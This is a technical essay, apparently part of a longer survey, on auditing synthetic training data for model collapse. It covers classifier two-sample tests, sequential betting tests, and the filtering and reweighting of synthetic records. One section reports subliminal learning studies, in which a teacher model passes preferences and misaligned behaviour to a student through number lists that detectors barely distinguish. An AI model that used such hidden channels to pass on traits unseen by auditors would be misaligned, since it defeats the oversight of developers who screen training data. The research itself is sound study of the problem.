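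Gu and colleagues also calculated a more cautious measure, using worst-case assumptions about the outputs they didn't examine. In the second experiment, it fell by only 2.4. They interpret a gap between the two measures as a sign of early collapse, but an auditor who used only the cautious one would have missed a nearly complete loss of variety. Neither measure is designed to detect a change that leaves variety intact, such as the moving mean in the worked example. A C2ST against the original data could detect both kinds of change.

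For images, *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) tracked the distance between the real and generated distributions over five generations, and also scored fidelity and diversity. With the fidelity and diversity scores, an auditor can tell a loss of quality from a loss of variety, which isn't possible with a single accuracy figure.

For tables, Diaz Ramos, Luzi and colleagues (2026) ran ten generations on the Adult census data in *Stable and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Educational Data with Empirical Marginals*. They retrained each generator from scratch on its own previous output, then compared the result with the original records. Their score averages how well single columns and pairs of columns match.

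| Generator | Score at generation 1 | Score at generation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| NPGC (their own) | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| TVAE | 89.3% | 65.6% |
| Copula-GAN | 88.9% | 49.3% |
| CTGAN | 86.3% | 57.4% |
| Parametric Gaussian copula | 84.5% | 78.7% |

The parametric copula was the worst of the five after one generation and the second best after ten, so an audit of the first generation would have been a poor guide to the tenth. NPGC samples from the stored observed distribution of each column, which helps it on a score that gives half its weight to single columns. It was stable, but a discriminator separated its first-generation output from real data with an average AUC of 0.80 over five datasets.

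### Has anyone run the test at every generation?

No published experiment seems to run an ordinary C2ST after every generation of recursive training and report how the result changes. Diaz Ramos and colleagues come close, because their score compares every generation with the original records and uses Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparisons for numerical columns. But they report the discriminator's AUC only for single-generation data. The claim that a C2ST would detect accumulated drift therefore rests on theory and on indirect evidence, such as the fall in Diaz Ramos and colleagues' scores over ten generations.

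In *Self-Improving Tabular Language Models via Iterative Reward-Guided Post-Training*, Long, Afonja and colleagues (2026) trained a new discriminator in every generation, but used it to improve the generator. In each of five rounds, a language model generated table rows, and the researchers trained a random forest to distinguish them from real rows. The forest then scored a second batch, and the researchers updated the language model to favour rows with scores near 1/2, where the forest's classification was least certain.

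The generator moved closer to the real data rather than drifting away. Averaged over five datasets, a discriminator's AUC fell from 0.82 before the process to 0.68 after it. The improvement came from the discriminator, which brought information about real records into every round. When random scores replaced the discriminator's scores for the rows, the results on the Adult data were almost the same as the starting generator's.

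A falling AUC is weaker evidence here than in an audit, because the generator was trained to lower it. Long and colleagues acknowledge this and report other measures. When they used the same synthetic rows to train the forest and to update the generator, the synthetic data moved much closer to the real data on some measures, but the generator leaked its training records. An attacker could tell training records from held-out ones with an AUC between 0.66 and 0.81, compared with about 0.5 when they used separate batches for the two steps. An auditor should therefore use a discriminator that played no part in training the generator, and also check for copied records.

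## How can the test be repeated without piling up false alarms?

An auditor who tests every generation has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose twenty generations all match the real data, and she runs an independent test of each one at the 5% level. The chance that no test rejects is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so she has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Testing one generator repeatedly as data arrive also piles up false alarms. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that guarantees for a fixed sample size do not extend to continuous monitoring. An auditor who recalculates the accuracy after every new test example and compares it with the usual 5% threshold for that sample size is certain to get a false alarm eventually, even if the generator is perfect.

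### Dividing the 5% among the tests

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For twenty tests and an overall level of 5%, the auditor runs each test at 0.25%. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%, even if the tests are not independent because they share a reference sample. *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* (2022) reports a simulation in which the correction restored control of false alarms under continuous monitoring.

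Controlling false alarms this way reduces the test's power. For a discriminator with a true accuracy of 0.55 and 620 test examples, power falls from 80% to under 40%. Getting back to 80% takes about 1,330 examples per test.

She also has to know in advance how many tests she will run. If she doesn't, she can give test number k 1/(k(k + 1)) of the 5%, because these fractions never add up to more than 1. The hundredth test then has a significance level of about 0.0005%, and the same discriminator needs about 2,800 test examples for 80% power.

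### Betting on the labels

*Testing by betting* lets the auditor look at the evidence after every example. She starts with one unit of wealth. A fair coin flip determines whether the next example will be real or synthetic, the discriminator predicts which it is, and she bets a fraction b of her wealth on the prediction. Her wealth is multiplied by 1 + b if the prediction is right and by 1 − b if it is wrong.

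If the null hypothesis is true, the guess is right half the time, so her average wealth stays at 1. Suppose she plans to stop as soon as she has 20 units. If she got there more than 5% of the time, her average wealth on stopping would be above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance that her wealth ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1/20, however long she plays, which is a case of *Ville's inequality*. She rejects the null hypothesis if her wealth reaches 20, so the false alarm rate is at most 5%.

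Now suppose that the discriminator's true accuracy is 0.55 and b = 0.1. The logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0050

per example. The threshold is ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so she can expect to reach it after about 600 examples.

For the same discriminator accuracy, the wait depends on the size of the bet. At b = 0.05 it is about 800 examples. At b = 0.2 the average growth is slightly negative, so she may never reach the rejection threshold.

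The waiting time also varies a lot. With b = 0.1, half of all runs reach 20 within about 460 examples, but an 80% chance of reaching it takes about 870. If she had only 620 examples, betting would have a power of about 65%, compared with 80% for the ordinary accuracy test. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) likewise reports that betting methods often lose substantial power when the maximum sample size is fixed. The ordinary test is the better choice for an auditor who will check the result only once.

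### Learning between bets

The 5% guarantee requires only that the next label is a fair coin toss, given everything the auditor has seen so far. No discriminator trained on earlier examples can predict it, so she can retrain the discriminator or switch to a different kind after any bet. But she must bet on each example before using its label for training. If the discriminator had already memorised the labels, she would win every bet, and at b = 0.1 her wealth would pass 20 after 32 examples, even with a perfect generator.

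She also doesn't need a separate test set, because she uses each example first to test the discriminator and then to train it.

She can bet more when the discriminator is more confident. Lhéritier and Cazals (2018), in *A Sequential Non-Parametric Multivariate Two-Sample Test*, turned classifiers that learn one example at a time into sequential tests. Their statistic amounts to multiplying the wealth by twice the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label. If the classifier gives an example a 0.8 probability of being synthetic, the wealth is multiplied by 1.6 when the example is synthetic and by 0.4 when it is real.

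The log wealth then grows by ln 2 minus the log loss per example. This difference also gave the earlier lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Ramdas (2026), in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting*, proves that no valid betting method can have a higher long-run growth rate than the divergence, and constructs one that reaches this limit for any two distributions. In the mortgage example the divergence is 0.216, so with the best discriminator the auditor can expect to reach a wealth of 20 after about 14 examples.

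Staking all the wealth on each bet is risky while the discriminator is still learning, because a few overconfident mistakes can wipe out earlier gains. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, therefore stake at most half of the wealth and adjust that fraction according to how earlier bets turned out. When they compared the two approaches on pairs of normal distributions with different means, staking everything worked better with the best possible classifier, but the adjustable stake worked better when the classifier had to learn.

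They also suggest a final step for an auditor who runs out of data before her wealth reaches 20. She draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and rejects if her wealth is at least 20U. With a final wealth of 8, for example, she has a 40% chance of rejecting. The false alarm rate stays within 5%, provided she draws only once.

### How well betting works in experiments

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on 802 photographs of faces, with happy, neutral and surprised expressions in one sample and afraid, angry and disgusted ones in the other. They compared a small neural network with a betting test based on MMD, over 200 random orderings of the photographs. With enough photographs, both tests detected the difference every time, but the network needed fewer. They also report that earlier researchers found Lhéritier and Cazals's tests weaker in practice than the MMD test.

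Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, bet on whole batches. They train the discriminator on all earlier batches and use it to predict the new batch's labels. They then multiply the wealth by the probability the discriminator gives to the correct labels, divided by the probability the best-fitting constant guess gives to them. Because the constant guess is fitted to the data, the auditor doesn't need to know the proportions of real and synthetic examples in advance.

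One task was to distinguish real handwritten digits from a sample in which 50%, 70% or all of the digits came from a DCGAN. Across 100 runs at each sample size, betting had more power than three ordinary classifier tests at all three levels, and its false alarm rate stayed below 5%. On the face photographs, it had less power than the ordinary tests with small samples but was the first to reach 100% power. The comparison somewhat favors betting, because the ordinary tests used only a seventh of the data for testing.

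The test generally needed the fewest examples with batches of 16 or 32. Larger batches required more examples but fewer rounds of training. Batches of eight reduced the test's power on the digits, which Pandeva and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

Ramdas tested whether updating a network's features during the test helps. He started with a network trained to recognise digits, then rotated every image by 90 degrees and used the network to separate 3s from 8s. One version retrained only the final layer as the test went on, and the other also updated the features. Updating the features increased the growth in log wealth from 0.79 to 1.03 per pair of images. In a harder task, where both samples contained both digits in different proportions, updating the features delayed rejection by about four pairs on average. When the two samples had the same distribution, neither version raised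 more than three false alarms in 200 runs.

An auditor who can't tell which version will do better can give half of her starting wealth to each and add up the results. Her total is always at least half of what she would have had by giving all of it to the better one.

### Drift that starts late

With recursive training, the first generations may be good and the later ones bad. An auditor who bets throughout loses money on the good ones. In the example with b = 0.1, her typical wealth after 600 examples from a perfect generator is about 0.05. If the generator then drifts until the discriminator's accuracy is 0.55, she needs about 1,200 more examples to reach 20, instead of 600. An adjustable stake reduces this loss because it shrinks when she is losing.

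Jang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, avoid betting for this reason. They monitor whether the images reaching a deployed model still resemble its training images. Their discriminator also classifies each example before training on it, but they measure its accuracy only over a window of recent examples, so old results don't offset new evidence.

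In one experiment, the incoming images changed from 60 breeds of dog to 60 others. The method detected the change in at least 80% of runs after 190 new images, compared with 720 when the researchers used half of the examples only for testing. A test based on a later classifier by Lhéritier and Cazals never reached 80%. A deep kernel test needed 180 images, but its false alarm rate was about 2%, above the permitted 1%.

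That 1% limit applies to each check, not to the whole period of monitoring. A hundred independent checks at this level would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. That risk may be fine if an alarm only prompts someone to look at the data, but not if it stops a training run.

To keep the 5% limit for the whole run, the auditor can divide her starting wealth into twenty accounts of 0.05 and open one for each generation. The total is still a fair game, so she rejects if it ever reaches 20. A new account must grow 400-fold to reach 20 on its own, which takes about 1,200 examples at an accuracy of 0.55. The drawback is much the same as with a late start, but the wait no longer grows as good generations go by.

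### Using the same reference sample again

Every time a betting test bets on a real example, it needs a real record that the discriminator hasn't seen. Jang and colleagues instead draw real examples at random from a fixed set, which works for them because they can treat that set as the distribution they are monitoring. In an audit, however, the reference sample stands for a larger population, and the discriminator can learn to recognise the sample's records.

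Suppose the reference sample has 1,000 distinct records and the auditor has already drawn from it 1,000 times, putting each record back. About 63% of the records have then appeared at least once. A discriminator that calls those records real and everything else synthetic is right about 82% of the time, even if the generator is perfect. The auditor's wealth will soon pass 20 and trigger a false alarm.

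The solution is to use each real record for only one bet. If new real data are scarce, the auditor can divide the reference sample into parts before the first generation and leave each part untouched until its planned test. For example, a sample of 12,000 records gives twenty parts of 600. With an equal number of synthetic examples, each part allows about 1,200 bets.

Reusing a reference sample is less risky with ordinary tests if the auditor trains a new discriminator each time and the results don't influence the generator. The Bonferroni correction still works under those conditions. But an unusual reference sample can cause false alarms in many generations at once, so several rejections are not independent confirmation of a fault.

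### Adjusting the generator until it passes

If a developer revises the generator after each failed test, the main danger is a false pass. Suppose he tries twenty versions that all have the same flaw, and each test has 80% power. Each version has a 20% chance of passing, so if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 99%. If he reuses one reference sample for all the tests, he can also fit the generator to that sample's accidental features.

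The auditor should therefore test the chosen version again on real data that played no part in the choice. This test still has 80% power, so it will probably reject the flawed version. If it does and the developer tries again, the auditor needs another fresh sample. If she approves generators with an equivalence test, she also has to divide her 5% false-approval rate among the attempts, because twenty unacceptable versions would otherwise have up to a 64% chance of at least one approval.

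A betting test remains valid while the generator changes, as long as the real records are fresh. Ramdas's proof allows the shared distribution of real and synthetic data to depend on anything that happened earlier, including test results. But a wealth of 20 is evidence only that at least one version failed to match the real data. To judge the latest version, the auditor must open a new account for it with its own share of the starting wealth.

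If a discriminator helped train the generator, the final test should use a different kind of discriminator as well as new records, because rerunning the same kind on new records won't reveal a fault it can't detect.

### Changing the features after seeing the results

An auditor who finds no difference in the pixels may try a pretrained network's features, then another network's, until one test is significant. With twenty independent attempts at the 5% level, she again has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Attempts on the same examples are usually correlated, which makes a false alarm less likely, but the chance is still above 5%. To keep it at 5%, she can choose the features using only the training examples, or test her final choice on a fresh sample.

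A betting test is more flexible because the auditor can change the features between bets. Ramdas requires that the features and all preprocessing, including any averages used to rescale the data, depend only on earlier examples. New features apply only to future bets, and past wins and losses stand. If she recalculated her past wealth with the new features, she would be betting on labels she had already seen.

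If she chooses several sets of features at the start, she can test them side by side. With four sets, she gives each a quarter of her starting wealth and rejects if the total reaches 20. Even if the difference shows up in only one set, that set's wealth only has to multiply by four times as much as it would if she tested it alone, which takes about 280 extra examples at an accuracy of 0.55.

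## Does removing distinguishable data protect the next model?

Deleting the records that a discriminator scores as most likely to be synthetic protects the next model only if the features that distinguish those records from real ones are also the features that harm the model. Often they are different features.

Suppose 10% of the labels in a real dataset are wrong, and a generator produces similar records with correct labels. The total variation distance is 0.1, so the best discriminator is 55% accurate, but a model would probably learn more from the synthetic data than from the real data. In the example of the missing drug reaction, the best possible accuracy was only 50.5%, but a model trained on the synthetic records would learn nothing about the reaction.

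### Choosing training data by its apparent source

*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, by Joss Armstrong of Ericsson, treats detection and training value as separate questions. Armstrong first measured how well classifiers recognise the source of texts about financial risk. A classifier that counts words and word pairs correctly identified which of seven generators produced a text 98.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 53.1% after a model paraphrased the texts, and to 29.0% after a model rewrote them in the style of company filings. Generated texts remained almost perfectly separable from human ones, with an AUC above 0.9999 before and after every kind of rewriting. Genre may explain some of that separability, because the generated texts were summaries and the human ones were paragraphs from company filings.

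Armstrong then trained models on their own output. Each chain started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and ran for three generations. In each generation, the current model wrote one text for each of 160 prompts, a selection rule kept 80 of them, and Armstrong fine-tuned the model on those 80. Armstrong measured perplexity on 200 human paragraphs written before 2020, which were not used in the selection.

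One rule used a detector that classified each text as human or as the output of one of seven known generators. It kept the texts with the least recognisable source, meaning those for which the detector's top two answers were closest in probability. Another rule kept the texts that were most predictable under a fixed reference model.

| Rule for keeping 80 of 160 texts | Chains | Average rise in perplexity per generation |
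|---|---|---|
| Least recognisable source | 5 | 7.367 |
| Lowest perplexity under the reference model | 5 | 7.543 |
| Random draw | 3 | 7.390 |

The planned comparison was between the first two rules. Of the 252 ways to divide the ten chains into two groups of five, 188 give a difference at least as large as the observed 0.176, so the p-value is 0.746. The two rules did choose different texts, agreeing on only 36 or 37 of the 80, when two random draws would share 40 on average. The random control's average was between those of the two rules, and neither rule was clearly better than choosing at random.

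But the experiment could easily have missed a useful difference. The 95% interval runs from 0.79 points per generation in favour of the perplexity rule to 1.27 points against it. Armstrong estimates that the power was 16% for a true difference of half a point, 48% for one point, and 80% for about 1.5 points, which is a fifth of the total rate of degradation. Detecting half a point with 80% power would require about 33 chains per rule instead of five.

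The result also depended on when Armstrong measured it. After one generation, the perplexity rule produced the better model for all five random seeds that the two rules shared. This advantage did not last, so an auditor who stopped after one generation might have recommended the wrong rule.

Above all, every text in every pool was synthetic, so the experiment did not test filtering synthetic data out of a mixture. The source detector had not trained on outputs from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, although two of its seven generators were larger Qwen models. When the detector was unsure about a text, that didn't mean the text was probably human. The experiment tested ranking one model's outputs by how recognisable they are, and it gives no reason to think that this ranking helps.

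### Distinguishable data that helps

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) trained over 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text by rewriting some web pages in clear, encyclopedic English, rewriting others as questions and answers, and writing textbook chapters on topics drawn from the pages. The researchers measured each trained model's loss on varied, held-out English text.

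| Training data | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| One third rewritten pages, two thirds web | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster, given plenty of data |
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |

A discriminator would easily detect the pages in question-and-answer form, and probably the other synthetic text as well. A developer who deleted everything it detected would have lost the rewritten pages, which made training much faster, along with the textbooks, which were harmful in large amounts. The discriminator's accuracy would not have shown how each affected training, or that about 30% was a good share for the rewritten pages.

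Kang and colleagues also compared how often each token appeared in the training data and in the test data. The ordinary web pages matched the test data most closely, but the models trained on them weren't the best. This comparison is crude, since two texts can have the same token counts and differ in meaning, but it is direct evidence that the dataset closest to the test data need not be the most useful one.

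This result may not apply to synthetic text in general, for two reasons. The web pages were unfiltered, so the rewriting may have helped partly by cleaning up bad pages, and a developer who starts with cleaner pages may gain less. The experiment also covered only one generation, with each model trained on the output of a fixed generator. An advantage in one generation could shrink or reverse in a chain of models, just as the ranking of the parametric copula and the other table generators changed over ten generations.

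### Harm that a discriminator barely detects

In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait from the model that generated its training data, although the data seem unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. In a typical experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. Afterwards, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before. The researchers also passed on misaligned behaviour this way, and used code and written-out reasoning as well as numbers.

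*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models and added actors and politicians to the animals. One Qwen student, trained on number lists from a teacher told to favour Donald Trump, named him in about 78% of its answers. A control student, trained on lists from the same model without that instruction, named him in about 0.06%. The effect varied a great deal. Students sometimes became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal, and a Mistral model showed almost no effect.

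Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to distinguish lists generated by a teacher with a trait from control lists. Its AUC was only 0.53, and they concluded that the two kinds were not meaningfully separable. With 2,000 test lists of each kind, however, an AUC of 0.53 is more than three standard deviations above chance, so a C2ST would reject the null hypothesis that both kinds come from the same distribution.

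The two distributions must differ, because if they were equal, students trained on them would behave alike on average. The Trump student is a kind of discriminator that combines evidence from 10,000 lists. One answer from a student is therefore strong evidence of which dataset it trained on, even though a single list provides almost none.

For the same reason, the usual tolerances offer no protection. If the scores are roughly normal, an AUC of 0.53 corresponds to an accuracy of about 52%. With enough data, the lists would therefore pass an equivalence test with the 53% tolerance from the earlier example.

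The auditor needs a reference sample of lists from the same model without the trait, but outside an experiment she usually has only real data. Qwen's lists contained too many numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678, whether or not the teacher had a favourite animal, so a comparison with truly random numbers would reject both kinds of list. Even with the right control lists, she could not tell from a rejection whether the trait was a love of pandas or something dangerous.

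An auditor could not find and delete the lists responsible if the signal is spread over the whole dataset. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using several versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists. Then they took lists from the unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw that followed those frequencies, so no number depended on the prompt or on the other numbers. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. With OLMo, another family of open models, such lists produced only 5% to 36%, so more of the signal there must lie in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

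Whether a trait passes from teacher to student also depends on the student and on how the developer trains it. Starting from the same model as the teacher helps but isn't necessary. In Tang and colleagues' main experiment, 97% of students that started from the same model as their teacher showed a stronger preference than every control student. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, 14% of students did, and their preferences were usually much weaker.

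Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the training method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest when this addition was of medium size, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole network. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without one.

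The title is overstated, because Tang and colleagues did transmit a preference by fine-tuning a whole Pythia network. But both studies show that the same records can be harmless in one training run and harmful in another. A two-sample test uses only the records, so it can't predict whether they will be harmful in a given run.

### What a filter does to the mixture

A developer with a mixture of real and synthetic records can use a discriminator to filter it. Suppose a share *a* of the records is real, and the filter rejects real records at a rate *r* and keeps synthetic ones at a rate *s*. The real share of what remains is

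a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)s]

If a dataset has 500 real and 500 synthetic records, a filter with r = 0.1 and s = 0.2 keeps 450 real records and 100 synthetic ones. This raises the real share from 50% to 82%, but removes 45% of the data.

The filter always multiplies the ratio of real to synthetic records by (1 − r)/s, here 4.5. If only 10% of the records are real at the start, it raises their share to just 33% and discards 73% of the data. If none are real, as in Armstrong's chains, the share stays at zero however good the filter is.

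A filter becomes less effective as the generator improves. The share of real records it rejects (r) plus the share of synthetic records it keeps (s) can't fall below 1 minus the total variation distance between the real and synthetic distributions. With a distance of 0.04, a filter that rejects half of the real records must keep at least 46% of the synthetic ones. If half of the records were real to begin with, the filter would raise that share to 52% at most, and would discard more than half of the data to do so.

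Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, derive the formula and study what happens when a developer filters in every generation. Their model is very simple. It learns how often each word follows a given context by counting. Each generation trains on a new batch that mixes fresh real text with the previous model's output. For large batches, the expected squared error is approximately

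new error = sampling error + (1 − real share)² × previous error

If the batch size and real share stay the same, the error settles at the sampling error divided by 1 − (1 − real share)². The sampling error is inversely proportional to the number of records. Filtering therefore lowers the error by raising the real share, but raises it by leaving fewer records.

The table applies this formula to the example's numbers to show how much the lost records matter. It lists each error as a multiple of the error of the first model, which was trained on 1,000 real records.

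| What the developer does in each generation | Records used | Real share | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on all 1,000 records | 1,000 | 50% | 1.33 |
| Filters and trains on what is left | 550 | 82% | 1.88 |
| Filters perfectly and trains on what is left | 500 | 100% | 2.00 |
| Filters about 1,820 records to get 1,000 | 1,000 | 82% | 1.03 |

Filtering improves the model only if the developer replaces the records it removes. Otherwise it makes the model worse, and a filter that makes no mistakes does the most harm. The previous model's errors are purely random here and average out to zero, so its output is a noisy summary of earlier real data, and deleting it discards that information.

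Real generators also make systematic errors, such as the noise that diffusion models leave in every image. These errors bias the next model in the same direction each time, so there is more to gain from removing the records that contain them. The table gives reason for caution with small datasets, but it doesn't show that filtering usually fails.

The analysis also assumes that the filter's mistakes don't depend on what a record says, which is rarely true. A detector may be unreliable on kinds of document it hasn't seen. The detectors described earlier, for example, gave most human texts from an unfamiliar subject a high probability of being machine-written. Suppose 5% of the real documents are legal contracts, and the filter rejects 60% of the contracts but only about 7% of everything else. Overall it still rejects 10% of real documents, but the share of contracts among the real documents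 it keeps falls from 5% to 2.2%. The filter has then caused the loss of rare cases that it was meant to prevent. The developer can check for this by measuring the rejection rate separately for each kind of real document.

Bakshi and Chakraborty also prove a limit on any selection method. If later data depend on the real distribution only through the original sample, some method applied to that sample does at least as well, for the usual kinds of loss, as anything trained on the later data. To improve on the first model, the developer needs fresh information about the real distribution. A filter can raise the share of fresh real records in a mixture, but it can't supply that information if the mixture contains no such records.

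### An experiment with real and synthetic text together

Armstrong's experiment left open whether a detector helps when the pool does contain human text. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, had already tested this with two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. In each generation, they mixed human Wikipedia text with text from earlier models and removed the labels. A detector trained on other datasets then estimated the probability that each text was written by a human. They drew the next training set at random, giving texts with higher estimates a higher chance of being picked.

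The experiments continued to generation 9. Models trained on the whole pool got steadily worse, while those trained on the selected texts did not. By then, selection had reduced perplexity by 26% in one setting and by 1.5% to 7.5% in the other eleven. The 26% reduction was for GPT-2 sampling directly from its predicted probabilities, which had produced incoherent text that a detector could easily recognise.

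When half of the pool was human, selection gave better models than training on human text alone. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is valuable, but extra training may explain part of the gain. Their method draws 1.5 texts for every text in the pool, which here is three times the number of human texts. A control that repeated the human texts to match that number would separate the two explanations.

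So a detector can protect the next model when the data includes human text and the synthetic text is bad enough. Both models were small, with at most 360 million parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned them instead of training them from scratch. A better generator would cause less damage, and its text would be harder to distinguish from human text.

A developer can test a filter on his own data by training one model on all the data, one on the filtered data, and one on a random subset as large as the filtered data. Comparing the filtered model with the random-subset model shows whether the filter selects better than chance, and comparing it with the full-data model shows whether the benefit of filtering outweighs the loss of records. He should repeat all three with several random seeds, since Armstrong's five chains per rule were too few to detect a moderate difference.

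### Reweighting instead of deleting

A filter gives every record it keeps the same weight. *Reweighting* gives each synthetic record a training weight equal to the odds that it is real. The earlier method for matching prompts used the same kind of weight, but here it comes from the score of the whole record. A record with a score of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

If the scores are correct, these weights turn the synthetic distribution into the real one. Each weight equals the odds, p/q, so multiplying a record's synthetic probability, q, by its weight gives its real probability, p.

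In the mortgage example, the impossible customers have a score of 1 and get a weight of zero. The others have a score of 1/3 and get a weight of 2. Customers with both a mortgage and payments go from 25% of the synthetic data to 50% of the total weight, as do customers with neither. This matches the real distribution exactly, but half of the synthetic records no longer count.

Reweighting can't restore a case the generator never produces, because there is no record to weight. *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (Grover, Song and colleagues, 2019) states the general condition that the generator must give some probability to everything that can occur in the real data. If no synthetic patient has a particular drug reaction, no choice of weights will teach the next model about it.

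Cases that the generator produces too rarely are almost as hard to restore. Suppose 1% of real patients have the reaction but only 0.01% of synthetic ones do, so the correct weight is 100. Among 10,000 synthetic patients, about one would be expected to have the reaction. That patient would count as 100 patients in training, and the next model may learn that patient's age and other diagnoses as if they were typical of the reaction. The developer would do better to add real records of such cases.

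Grover and colleagues tested the method on handwritten characters, using a generator that is now old. Their dataset had over 1,600 characters but only 20 examples of each, so more examples could in principle help a classifier.

| Training data | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real images | 66.03% |
| Generated images | 44.31% |
| Generated images, reweighted | 44.81% |
| Real and generated images | 66.00% |
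| Real and generated images, generated ones reweighted | 68.18% |

Adding the generated images to the real ones improved accuracy by about two points with weighting, but made no difference without it. Reweighting barely helped when the generated images were used alone, so they were useful only as a supplement to real ones.

The discriminator is sensitive to superficial flaws, so the weights are too. Grover and colleagues found that some reasonable characters had very low weights, in one case perhaps because of a tiny blurred speck beside the character. If every generated image has such a flaw, as with the checkerboard pattern described earlier, all the weights are close to zero. After rescaling, a few images may dominate the training set only because the flaw was slightly fainter in them.

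Grover and colleagues suggest ways to limit this. The developer can raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which brings the weights closer together. With a power of ½, for example, a weight of 100 becomes 10 and a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.1. He can also set a minimum weight. Both changes make the result more stable, but the weighted data no longer match the real distribution exactly, even if the discriminator is perfect. It is better to remove the superficial flaw first, if possible, and then calculate the weights.

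### Screening a corpus before training

All these methods need examples labelled real and synthetic. *SynthSentry* describes a way to screen a collection of text using only a sample of clean human writing. The method measures the variety of words, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much the text's predictability varies across several small language models. It combines these measurements into a single distance from the clean sample. A large distance suggests that the collection contains synthetic text.

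False alarms are a particular danger here because some human writing is naturally repetitive. The researchers tried two ways to set the threshold for each kind of text. The simpler one used the scores of the same 15 documents that defined clean text. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, this threshold flagged 21% of clean documents in the legal, clinical and encyclopedic categories. Tightening the nominal rate to 1% hardly helped, since 15 scores provide very little information about the most extreme 1%.

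The other method set the threshold by repeatedly resampling a separate set of 100 clean documents. False alarm rates then fell to 4–7% at the 5% level and 0–2% at the 1% level. Here too, an auditor should not calibrate a test on the data used to fit it. The rates are rough because each comes from only 90 test documents, so four false alarms, or 4.4%, are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 11%. Apart from the source code, the documents were also written from templates, and real contracts or patient notes would vary more.

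The researchers then tested whether deleting suspicious text helps the next model. They put eight invented facts into a small text collection that was 70% synthetic and divided it into 37 pieces. They deleted the pieces with the highest scores, fine-tuned a small language model on the rest, and checked how many of the facts it could recall.

| Share of pieces deleted | Facts recalled, repetitive templates | Facts recalled, model-written text |
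|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 60% | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 75% | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The synthetic text had done little or no harm, so deleting it brought no benefit. At 75%, one collection had no synthetic pieces left and the other had only two, so the screen had started to delete the documents that contained the facts. The model could recall only as many facts as there were documents left.

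The experiment's design made harm from synthetic text unlikely. Every model trained for the same 40 steps on a tiny collection, so it saw each fact often enough to memorise it despite the surrounding synthetic text. The experiment therefore can't show whether screening helps when synthetic text does damage, though it does show why a developer shouldn't delete a fixed share of the data without knowing roughly how much is synthetic.

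*SynthSentry* also includes no recursive test. The researchers planned five rounds of generation, but all the synthetic text came from either handwritten templates or a single round. The results therefore don't show whether the score rises with each generation, or whether screening between generations would slow a model's decline.
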